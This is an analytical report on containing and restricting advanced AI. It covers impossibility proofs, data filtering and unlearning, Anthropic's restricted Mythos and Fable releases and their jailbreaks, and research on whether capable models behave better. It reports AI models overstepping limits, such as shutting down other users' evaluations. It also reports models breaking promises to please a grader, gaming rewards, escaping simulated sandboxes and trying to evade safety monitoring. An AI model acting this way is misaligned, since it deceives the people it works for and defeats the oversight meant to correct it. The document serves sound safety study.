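Operators would not need to rely on a gatekeeper's judgment if a program could determine whether an AI was safe to release. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no program can do this for every possible AI. The proof builds on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general procedure answers this correctly for every program and input.

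Suppose that someone has written a perfect checker, Harm(R, D). It always finishes, and it always gives the correct answer to whether program R, run on input D, will harm people. Now take any program T with any input I, and put them inside a new program, HaltHarm(T, I), which has two steps:

1. Run T on I.
2. Then carry out an action that harms people.

The first step harms nobody, because T runs in isolation from the outside world. HaltHarm reaches the second step, which does harm, if and only if T stops. Checking whether HaltHarm is harmful would therefore reveal whether T stops. This would work for every T and I, so the checker would solve the halting problem. Turing showed that no program can solve it, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

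Alfonseca and colleagues move from harm to containment by defining a machine as containable if some control strategy blocks it whenever there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise". They assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program, including programs like HaltHarm, so no single procedure can contain every such machine by their definition.

The proof shows only that no universal test can determine when to open a sandbox. It leaves open whether a sandbox can hold a system, because it is about predicting harm, and a sandbox blocks a connection whether or not the program would have misused it. The proof even relies on isolation, since its first step is safe only if T cannot affect the outside world. The Max Planck Society's press release about the paper, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, gave the public a broader claim than the proof supports.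 It quotes the co-author Iyad Rahwan as saying that the result makes the containment algorithm "unusable".

### Refusing whatever cannot be proved safe

In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge pointed out another gap. The theorem concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers work with particular ones. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Similarly, a program that prints one sentence and stops is entirely predictable, and engineers have proved important properties of much larger programs.

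An operator can use this gap by giving up half of the definition of containment. For example, a filter could search for up to an hour for a proof that a program is harmless, then let the program run if it finds one and block it otherwise.

| The program is | Filter finds a proof of safety | Filter finds no proof |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | It runs | The filter blocks it needlessly |
| Harmful | Impossible if the proof method is sound | The filter blocks it |

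This filter always finishes and never lets a harmful program through, but it does not contradict the theorem because it does not solve the halting problem. It allows HaltHarm only after proving that T runs forever. If it blocks HaltHarm, the operator cannot tell whether T stops or whether T runs forever and the filter failed to find a proof. Alfonseca and colleagues write that any practical method must accept some positive rate of error, but the theorem allows every error to be a safe program blocked needlessly. Many compilers, the programs that turn source code into software, make a similar trade-off. They reject some code that would have run correctly because they cannot prove that it handles its data properly.

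The proof also doesn't apply when running time is limited. The halting problem is hard because a program that is still running after a billion steps might stop at the next one. If the operator shuts every program down after N steps, a checker only has to simulate N steps and see whether the harmful action occurs. A limit on memory has a similar effect in principle. A program with m bits of memory and no outside input has at most 2^m states, and once it returns to an earlier state, it repeats forever.

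Neither method is a practical solution for today's AI systems. Simulating N steps of a program can take as much computation as running it, and a simulation of an AI that deals with people has to include their reactions. A program can also cause harm long after it has stopped, for example by printing a dangerous plan in its first second. The filter needs a precise definition of harm, and nobody knows how to write one that covers everything people care about. Even with such a definition, nobody can currently prove much about what a large neural network will do, so a filter that required proof would block almost everything useful. It is more realistic to prove a smaller claim, such as that a program can't write outside one folder.

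Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They argue that verifying only restricted kinds of programs will not help with a superintelligence, because solving problems such as epidemics and climate change requires a system with general abilities that takes the state of the world as input. CSER answers that even an AI better than people at every task they routinely face would not have to run arbitrary programs, so designers could build it to be more predictable. Today's coding agents, by contrast, routinely write and run new programs, but this obstacle comes from how people choose to build AI rather than from a mathematical limit.

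### Tools, services and a scientist without goals

People could also build AI that needs less containment. In a 2012 critique of Yudkowsky's institute, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished tools from agents. Both work out which action would best serve some purpose, but an agent then carries out the action, while a tool shows the result to a person. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which calculates and displays a route but leaves the driving to the user.

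In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler questions whether great ability has to belong to a single system. He describes a large collection of separate AI services, each with a bounded task such as translating documents, designing circuits or developing new services. Together they could match a superintelligent agent, and even automate AI research, without any one of them pursuing long-term goals. People could apply least privilege to each service. The weak point is the connections between services. A customer who links a planning service to one that writes code and another that runs it has built something that acts like an agent, even if each part is harmless alone.

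*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a system without goals, called Scientist AI, that would explain the world rather than act in it. One part would generate theories to account for data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with an explicit estimate of its uncertainty. People could use it for research or as a guardrail that assesses an agent's proposed actions and blocks those too likely to do harm. Alfonseca and colleagues proved that no such checker can be perfect, but their theorem doesn't rule out an approximate one that sometimes makes mistakes. The guardrail would still have to foresee the consequences of plans made by an agent that may be more capable than it is.

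The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that AI systems that only give advice will lose out to agents, for two reasons. The first is that a person who has to read and carry out every recommendation is slow and expensive, so a trading firm whose software places its own orders will beat one whose software only advises. The second is that agents would be more intelligent, because a system that can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how long to work on a problem learns and thinks better with the same resources.

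Events so far have supported the economic argument. Companies first sold language models mainly as chatbots and then put them in harnesses that let them act, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes the leading companies as increasingly focused on building generalist agents. The other argument also has some support, since a coding agent that runs its tests and reads the errors can correct mistakes that would have stayed in a single written answer.

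However, Gwern's argument predicts what people will choose and does not show that tools are impossible or useless. A hospital that wants a system to advise its doctors can still have one, and a guardrail could be valuable in a world full of agents. The argument is mainly a reason to doubt that voluntary, costly restraint will last. Someone who accepts it could reasonably conclude that restrictions need legal force.

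### Developers who do not contain their systems

Containing one company's AI does not make another company's AI safer. Suppose ten developers each run a system with an independent 2% chance per year of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster per year is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. If one developer contains its system perfectly, the chance falls only to about 17%. The benefit may be smaller if containment makes that developer's product less useful and its customers move to a less careful rival.

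This objection is strong against relying on one company's precautions, but much weaker against a default that everyone follows. If all ten developers adopt an imperfect measure that halves their risk, the chance of a disaster falls to about 10%, a much larger reduction than if only one developer contained its systems perfectly. A contained system might also help indirectly, by finding flaws in other people's software before an uncontained one exploits them, or by speeding up safety research while careful developers still have the most capable systems. Both uses depend on the careful developer staying ahead and on operators letting some useful output out of containment.

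### Whether safety measures postpone failure until it is worse

Another objection is that safety measures could increase the harm. *AI Safety* (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, 2024) compares AI development to a rock climber who is certain to fall. At four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. It would be kinder to refuse, because the chalk would only let her climb higher before falling, and she would die instead of breaking a few bones.

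The argument about AI has the same structure. Its first premise is that a serious failure will happen at some point. Cappelen and colleagues suggest counting a failure as serious if it is directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse people should expect the outcome to be. Safety measures delay the first failure, and AI grows more powerful in the meantime. So if people should not do what they expect to make things worse, they should not adopt the measures.

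One reply is that failure is not certain if the yearly risk falls fast enough. If the chance of failure stays at 10% a year, failure is certain in the long run. But if it starts at 10% and halves every year, the chance of ever failing is only about 19%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can keep improving in this way, because it depends on fallible people and devices, and because near-perfect safety requires precise control, while doing damage does not. They may be right, but the argument that failure is certain depends on this prediction about engineering and institutions.

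Another reply is mitigation, which means limiting the damage of a failure and includes containment. Suppose that the reachable damage doubles every year and a sandbox delays the first failure by two years. The failure is then four times as bad. But if the sandbox also cuts the damage by a factor of ten, the failure is only 0.4 times as bad as the earlier one would have been without the sandbox. In this example, the sandbox is worth having if it cuts the damage by more than a factor of four.

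Cappelen and colleagues answer that mitigation depends on the same fallible people, and that some damage, such as death, cannot be undone. They add that mitigation can make the timing of failures less predictable, which raises the average damage when damage grows quickly. If damage starts at 1 and doubles yearly, a failure after two years causes damage of 4. If the failure is equally likely to come after one year or three, the average damage is (2 + 8) / 2 = 5. They concede that a measure can both help the climber up and soften her fall, like handles fixed to the rock, and that providing it could be a great idea.

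The climbing comparison is also weak because refusing the chalk helps only if the climber gives up after a low fall. If developers carry on after an early disaster, society suffers both that disaster and the later, larger ones. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a terrorist plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city. Saving the village makes the first successful attack bigger, but saving it is still plainly right. They reply that nobody can be sure the later disasters will happen anyway, and that AI which seems safe may attract funding and bring a final catastrophe closer. These are reasons to be uncertain about the effect of a safety measure, but they do not show that abandoning safety would be better.

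*AI safety a climb to armageddon* argues that safety measures can make an eventual failure worse by letting AI systems become more powerful before it happens. A LessWrong post about the paper objects that the central measure many safety advocates want is a pause, which would stop systems from becoming more powerful. Withholding dangerous abilities is similar, because it keeps the system less powerful. Human approval is closer to the measures the paper criticizes, since it only makes failures rarer. A sandbox works more by limiting the damage from a failure, but it too can lead to a worse one if developers take a few years without incident as a reason to give stronger systems more access.

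## Removing or withholding dangerous abilities: experiments and restricted releases

A developer can keep a dangerous ability from the public in three ways: never teach it to the model, remove it after training, or keep it and limit who may use it. The third restricts access rather than capability, and it works only while the developer keeps the model's weights private, because anyone with a copy can run the model without its filters. Researchers have tested the first two mainly on biology, where they worry that a model could help someone build a weapon. The best-known case of the third involves hacking.

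### Filtering the training data

A language model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it processes a huge body of text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing documents about a subject before pretraining keeps a model ignorant of it. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (weights), on 550 billion tokens (fragments of words). They flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list, and a small classifier could then clear the harmless ones. The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining collection. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing power used for training.

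To measure the effect of filtering, O'Brien and colleagues asked the models about harmless facts that overlap with knowledge useful for biological weapons. The standard multiple-choice test was easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scored 46%. They therefore removed the questions that other models could answer without seeing the question, and added a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering caused no measurable loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading.

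Anthropic has tried filtering too. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and report a 33% fall in harmful knowledge, measured relative to chance. The raw scores fell less, from 33.7% to 30.8%, according to a summary of the paper. These scores are consistent with a four-option test, where guessing scores 25%. The margin above guessing then fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. The unfiltered model had little of this knowledge to lose, so the experiment is weak evidence about how filtering would affect a much more capable model.

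So far, filtering training data has had a greater effect on larger models, although they might be expected to fill in the gaps for themselves. Rathi and Radford's *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tests a filter that removes single tokens instead of whole documents, with medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. According to a summary of the paper, the largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did about as well in medicine as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power, and it kept its abilities in related fields.

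### What it costs to put the knowledge back

Filtering the training data is most useful for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, because it is the only one of the three methods that leaves no hidden dangerous ability to uncover. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own filtered models by training them further on the kind of text the filter had removed. The models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times longer than models with the best safeguards added after training.

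In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. This is compatible with the filter's resistance, because the attack used 300 million tokens, which is a lot compared with earlier attacks but only about 1/1,800 of the original training. The estimate assumes that the attacker already has a suitable collection of text, and they note that some attackers may also lack the skill to retrain a model. A filter may therefore stop a casual user but not a small, competent team.

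Maiwald and colleagues ran their own experiment on protein language models, which learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins instead of from text. Biologists usually publish such models openly. The team trained versions with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, both with viral proteins in the training data and with them filtered out. Both kinds became better at predicting the effects of mutations as they grew. On viral proteins, however, the filtered models gained only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones, compared with 99% as much on other proteins.

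The filter's effect varied between virus families, which the average does not show. Retroviruses accounted for about 77.5% of the largest model's loss in performance on the basic test of predicting missing parts of a sequence. They were also the only family with a clear loss on mutations, so the filter may have done little about many other viruses. Further training restored nearly all the lost performance at every model size. The cost rose with size but was only about $80 in the most expensive case.

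A filtered model can also use hazardous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and gave filtered models a passage containing each answer, and the models did well. An agent with a search tool could similarly use what it finds, though the added risk is limited because a person could run the same search without the model. A developer who keeps the weights private could take advantage of this ability by storing hazardous material in a separate library and opening it only to trusted users.

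Models' ability to reason may be a bigger problem for data filtering than their ability to search. In one test, Anthropic asked models to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's shell, a step in designing gene therapies. Its strongest general models beat specialised protein models without having been trained for the task. A model that reasons well enough may work out some of what a filter removed from its training data. Kyle O'Brien, first author of *Deep Ignorance*, has since warned on the forum LessWrong that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models and that even aggressive filtering will not remain effective as models improve.

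The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that filtering training data is more effective against broad domains of knowledge than against narrow behaviours. Virology is covered in a recognisable set of documents, but skill at breaking into computers depends on general skill at reading and writing code, so filtering out everything that teaches it would probably leave a model that programs poorly.

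### Removing an ability after training

Unlearning methods try to erase an ability from a finished model. One of the stronger methods, circuit breaking, trains the model so that hazardous text disrupts its internal processing but harmless text does not. This takes much less compute than training a model from scratch. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests on models that had not been tampered with, circuit breaking was about as effective as filtering, and slightly better on multiple-choice questions.

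O'Brien and colleagues report that a few hundred or fewer steps of further training consistently undo existing methods of this kind, even when the training text is harmless. Training on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly eroded circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models. A company that adapts an open model to its own documents could therefore remove the safeguard by accident.

This is probably because training of this kind rarely erases abilities. It tends to make a shallow change that leaves the ability intact, and a little more training exposes it again. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* likewise concludes from earlier work that removing an ability is extremely hard once a base model has it.

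Unlearning can still add to the protection that filtering provides. Circuit breaking stopped models from using hazardous passages that the testers supplied, which filtering could not do, though no combination of defences withstood further training and supplied passages together. O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false biology, expecting this to make the correct facts harder to teach later than if they had only been left out. But further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions.

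A newer technique falls between filtering and unlearning. During training, the developer steers hazardous knowledge into a small part of the model, then deletes that part before release. As Maiwald and colleagues point out, one training run can then produce two models, one with the knowledge for trusted users and one without it for everyone else. The leading companies have so far made a similar division more simply, by using one model with two sets of filters.

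### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not sell Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, to the public. The company judged that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a restricted release instead. Eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software would use the model to repair their own systems. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. It restricted the model because of what people might do with it, and assessed the model's own conduct separately.

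Anthropic gave examples of flaws that outsiders could check because the software's maintainers had already fixed them. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. Anthropic later used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws, of which it estimated that 6,202 were of high or critical severity.

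An outside test supported part of the claim. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found continued improvement on security puzzles and a significant advance on simulated attacks with many steps.

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in June. It distinguished discovery (finding a weakness in a program) from exploit development (writing code that takes advantage of it). Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about three months ahead. Some sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 scored as well as Mythos Preview and that its release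 had led to no catastrophe. According to Epoch AI, several of those comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one Anthropic's partners received.

The evidence on discovery is harder to interpret. Reports of serious flaws from 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Project Glasswing also paid for a lot of searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program, had already used other AI scanners on it, and Mythos Preview found one minor flaw. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already good at discovery and that the new one improved on them mostly by raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better.

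### One model under two names

The restriction lasted only until 9 June, when Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public as Claude Fable 5. Approved organisations got the same underlying model, with fewer safeguards, as Claude Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the company had gone from judging no existing safeguards sufficient to selling a public version in under three months.

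Fable 5 keeps its dangerous abilities, but classifiers monitor each conversation, and when they detect a request about hacking, biology, chemistry or copying the model, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. This switch happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. In tests where nobody tried to evade the classifiers, they stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive hacking tasks. Outside testers found no universal jailbreak (a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour) in more than 1,000 hours of attempts, although the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial.

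Three days after the release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check nationality quickly enough, so it cut off every customer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the ban to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and produce one demonstration of an exploit. When Anthropic tested other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model tested could produce the same demonstration. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

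The two sides were applying different standards of proof. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that no developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks and that recalling a model over one narrow case would halt nearly all new releases. That is a fair objection to a rule that treats any bypass as a failure, but it leaves the government with the harder task of judging how much a particular bypass adds to what criminals can already do. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have started to draft a scale for this, which scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds, how many tasks it covers, how easy it is to turn into an attack and how easy it is to discover.

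The restrictions also inconvenienced ordinary users. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that the June suspension caused frustration across the security and technology industries. Anthropic had set the classifiers to block many probably harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones would get through, and the new classifier flagged even more routine programming. The company then loosened the limits in stages. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August update that reduced biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%, mostly for health and classroom questions. A reduction that large suggests that the first setting was much broader than the danger required, although Anthropic knew this at the time and accepted it to release the model sooner.

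Since October, security workers have applied for one of three levels of access, which also cover the newest model, Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes who qualifies:

| Level | Typical work | Who may apply | Limit on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default |
| Red Team | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 |
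| Specialized | Test attacks on power grids or payments between banks | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | 25 |

This applies the principle of least privilege to people. An individual researcher can qualify for the first level with an identity document, while a testing firm must show accreditation or a record of past work to reach the second.

It also gives a few AI developers new influence over which defenders get the best tools. OpenAI has a similar programme, as Axios reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Governments also influence access. The US government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Defenders outside the United States may have to wait longest, since Mythos 5.1 was at first open only to a set of American organisations.

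### When defenders and attackers need the same skill

An AI model that can find software flaws is useful to attackers as well as to the people who repair them, and selective access is an attempt to let the defenders use it first. Releasing the ability to everyone at once would have favoured attackers at first, because an attacker needs only one flaw, while maintainers must repair each serious one and persuade users to install the repair. Withholding it from everyone would have left the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD for the next capable model or patient attacker to find.

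Anthropic has also tried restricting only part of the skill. Under a September update, announced in *Made with Fable 5.1*, the public model may look for flaws but not write exploits for them. Together with other refinements, this reduced interruptions from the hacking safeguards by about 60% per session in the company's coding tool. Epoch AI's findings give some support to this division. Finding flaws was already common among other models, but Mythos Preview was clearly ahead in developing exploits, so blocking that ability withholds the most.

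The ability to write exploits also helps defenders, though. Epoch AI suggests that Mythos Preview raised few false alarms partly because it could write an exploit to confirm that a flaw was real. A volunteer who maintains a small program and uses the public model gets a list of suspected flaws without that check, and has to sort through more of them by hand.

### Caps on computing power

A government could instead limit AI capabilities in general by capping computing power, as Aguirre proposes. A training cap limits how many operations a developer may use to train a model, and an inference cap limits how fast the finished system may run. Regulators can measure computation and speed without knowing what a model can do, which helps when capability tests are unreliable. But the caps restrict useful abilities, such as medical research, along with dangerous ones, such as hacking.

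A fixed cap also weakens every year. Suppose better algorithms multiply the value of each operation by g per year. After t years, a developer who trains at a cap of C operations gets what would once have taken

C × g^t

operations. The pace that Carlsmith cites, a tenfold saving in a little over two years, implies a g of about 3. With a cap of 10^27 operations, chosen here only as an example, the effect is as follows.

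| Years after the cap | Training at the cap is worth | Cap needed to hold ability steady |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 | 10^27 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^27 | 3.3 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| 4 | 81 × 10^27 | 1.2 × 10^25 |

A regulator could lower the cap each year, but then it would cover more companies and smaller data centres, and enforcement would get harder. The cap might also slow progress in algorithms, because finding better ones takes large experiments. If g fell to 1.5, training at the cap would be worth about five times as much after four years, instead of 81 times.

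Limiting only training would leave another way to increase capability, because a model usually does better with more computing time per task. A cap on computing per task would also weaken as newer models came to need less of it for the same results. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 on its low and medium settings equals or beats Fable 5 at a much lower cost, three months after Fable 5's release. Part of the saving is a price cut, so the lower cost is only a rough guide to the reduction in computing power.

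A cap would not protect a filtered model either. The most compute-intensive retraining in Maiwald and colleagues' experiments took at most 2.4 × 10^19 operations, and the example cap is about 40 million times higher.

### How long an ability stays withheld

Restricting access to a model keeps an ability out of reach only until someone else offers it without restrictions. Using sources from 2024, O'Brien and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are 6 to 12 months behind the leading private ones. Maiwald and colleagues now describe a gap of a few months. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend and open models follow the trend 6 to 12 months later, an open model should match its skill at exploits between May and November 2027. Both the seven-month lead and the 6-to-12-month lag are uncertain enough to shift those dates by half a year or more.

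Parts of the ability have already spread. The security company AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview, though recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it unprompted. Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, could shorten the delay further. Anthropic says it has identified large-scale attempts to copy its models this way, and it blocks requests that look like part of such an attempt.

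A developer that withholds an ability therefore gives people time to prepare, and the benefit depends on how they use it. In software, they can find and repair old flaws before open models make the search easy. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces a further $35 million in credits for groups that help open-source maintainers do this. Biology has no equivalent of a software update that reaches millions of machines overnight, so a few months' delay gives less protection there unless governments and laboratories use it to prepare vaccines, screening and other defences.

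## Are more capable models more trustworthy? Experimental evidence

Withholding an ability from models only postpones the decision about how far to trust models that have it. Many people hope that more capable models will need fewer restrictions because they understand instructions better and behave better. The evidence partly supports this hope, but a model can behave better than its predecessors and still be riskier.

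### Fewer mistakes, less misbehaviour, more damage

People who call more capable models safer may mean that these models make fewer mistakes, such as deleting the wrong file after misreading an instruction, or that they engage in less misbehaviour, such as deceiving a user or breaking a rule to finish a task. People who call them more dangerous may mean that they do more damage when they misbehave. All three claims can be true of the same model, because the first two are about how likely harm is and the third is about how severe it is.

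The invented figures below show how this could happen if the online shop replaced its coding agent's model with a more capable one.

| Per 10,000 tasks | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | 20, at $500 each | 5, at $500 each |
| Acts of misbehaviour | 4, at $5,000 each | 1, at $100,000 |
| All failures | 24 | 6 |
| Expected harm | $30,000 | $102,500 |

The newer model fails a quarter as often as the older one, but its expected harm is more than three times as high. It would be safer only if an act of misbehaviour cost less than $27,500.

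The newer model might do more damage because it is skilled enough to get into the payment system on its own, or because the shop was impressed by its record and gave it the password. If a sandbox kept the cost of misbehaviour at $5,000, the newer model's expected harm would fall to $7,500, a quarter of the older model's.

### Why Anthropic's best-behaved model carried the most risk

Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about a real model in April 2026. In the system card (a report on a new model's tests) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called it the best-aligned model the company had released "by a significant margin", but also judged that it probably carried more alignment-related risk than any earlier release. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, on LessWrong, reproduces the passage.

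Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses separately whether the model would attempt harmful actions and whether it would succeed, since harm of this kind requires both. Anthropic found no sign of dangerous long-term goals. But the model's skill in programming and security made it better at working around restrictions, and people gave it more autonomy than any earlier model. Inside Anthropic, it had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions the company was worried about, such as planting hidden flaws in code. Anthropic rated the overall risk, excluding honest mistakes and deliberate misuse by people, as very low but higher than for previous models.

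An ordinary request can lead a model to do wide damage. In one incident described in the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, a researcher asked an earlier version of the model to end one evaluation on a server. The model shut down all similar evaluations, including other users', despite specific warnings to be careful.

The favourable half of the judgment is less certain. Anthropic relied partly on experience with earlier models, which had shown no sign of hidden goals when widely used. It gave this argument less weight than before because the jump in capability was larger. Anthropic also relied on the premise that its tests would probably have detected a model with coherent bad aims. A critique from Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control untrusted AI, examines this premise.

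Behaviour did not improve steadily afterwards either. The later Mythos 5 behaved slightly worse than Mythos Preview on Anthropic's own tests. After Claude models broke into real systems during security tests, Anthropic acknowledged that nothing in its pre-release checks had indicated misalignment this severe. When it released Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic alignment risk from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty.

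### Training that teaches a model to please its grader

Developers improve language models partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards, which researchers call reward-seeking. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

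In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what models believed about their grader to test whether the models were seeking reward. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers trained these beliefs into the models instead of stating them in the prompt because a capable model may disbelieve such a statement or recognise it as a test.

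In one experiment, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then could not finish its task without it.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke it, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it thought would be rewarded. The same trend appeared across 14 coding tests in which the instilled preferences were trivial, such as quotation mark style. When the documents described a conflict between two authorities, neither of them a grader, the models' choices changed comparatively little over the run.

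The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time even before it saw any documents, so its dishonesty did not come from believing that the grader rewards completion. Believing that the grader rewards honesty, however, made it keep its word. These rates don't describe the o3 that customers used, because the tested versions had no safety training.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, describes a check of the method on two open models that Redwood Research had separately trained to cheat on tests. The results were what a working measure of reward-seeking should show. The average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points in one of them, compared with 33 in the unmodified model, and it changed far less in the other, which was a weaker cheat.

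The study cannot establish that capability causes reward-seeking, because the late version was both more capable and more heavily trained, and any effect could come from the training. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and found no such effect. One course project on another model does not refute the o3 result, but it is a reason to doubt that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seekers.

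### Eighty tasks that could reward cheating

An experiment in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) comes closer to separating the effect of training from that of capability. Anthropic trained a model of its large Opus class on 80 real training environments (tasks with their tools and graders). Models had cheated in each of these environments during earlier training runs, or a quality review had found it open to cheating.

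The company tested the trained model in simulated security scenarios, where another language model made up the output of every command. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated systems, including those of outside companies. In other tests, it was willing to tamper with its own reward function, give advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly try to get around safety monitoring so it could cheat.

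Anthropic ran the same security scenarios on the model as it was before this training and on several public models. None misbehaved as much. Since one comparison is between the same model with and without the extra training, a difference in general ability is unlikely to explain the result.

Ordinary training also contains some bad environments, though in a lower concentration than the experiment used. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped changing its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems that included reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Two months earlier, it had discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after the model began writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty.

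These faults arose partly because Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. A race to make models more capable can therefore worsen their behaviour even if capability itself does not.

### How a rare habit spreads

Cheating does not have to be common at the start of training to be common at the end. The *Beam Model Technical Report* borrows an equation from population genetics to predict which behaviours will spread. The prediction depends on how common a behaviour is at the start and on how much better it scores than the alternatives. Let s be the share of attempts that show the behaviour, and L its log-odds, ln(s / (1 − s)). In simplified form, with a constant scoring advantage g and a constant c for the training recipe, after t rounds

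L = L₀ + c × g × t

Suppose a model cheats in 1 of 1,000 attempts, so L₀ is about −6.9, and c × g is 0.01. Cheating reaches half of all attempts after about 690 rounds and 96% after 1,000. If the advantage is half as large, cheating reaches only 13% after 1,000 rounds. A behaviour that scores worse than the alternatives becomes rarer by the same rule, so a small improvement in the grader can greatly change the finished model.

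Van der Weij and colleagues' *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026) develops a more general framework for measuring the pressures in training that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

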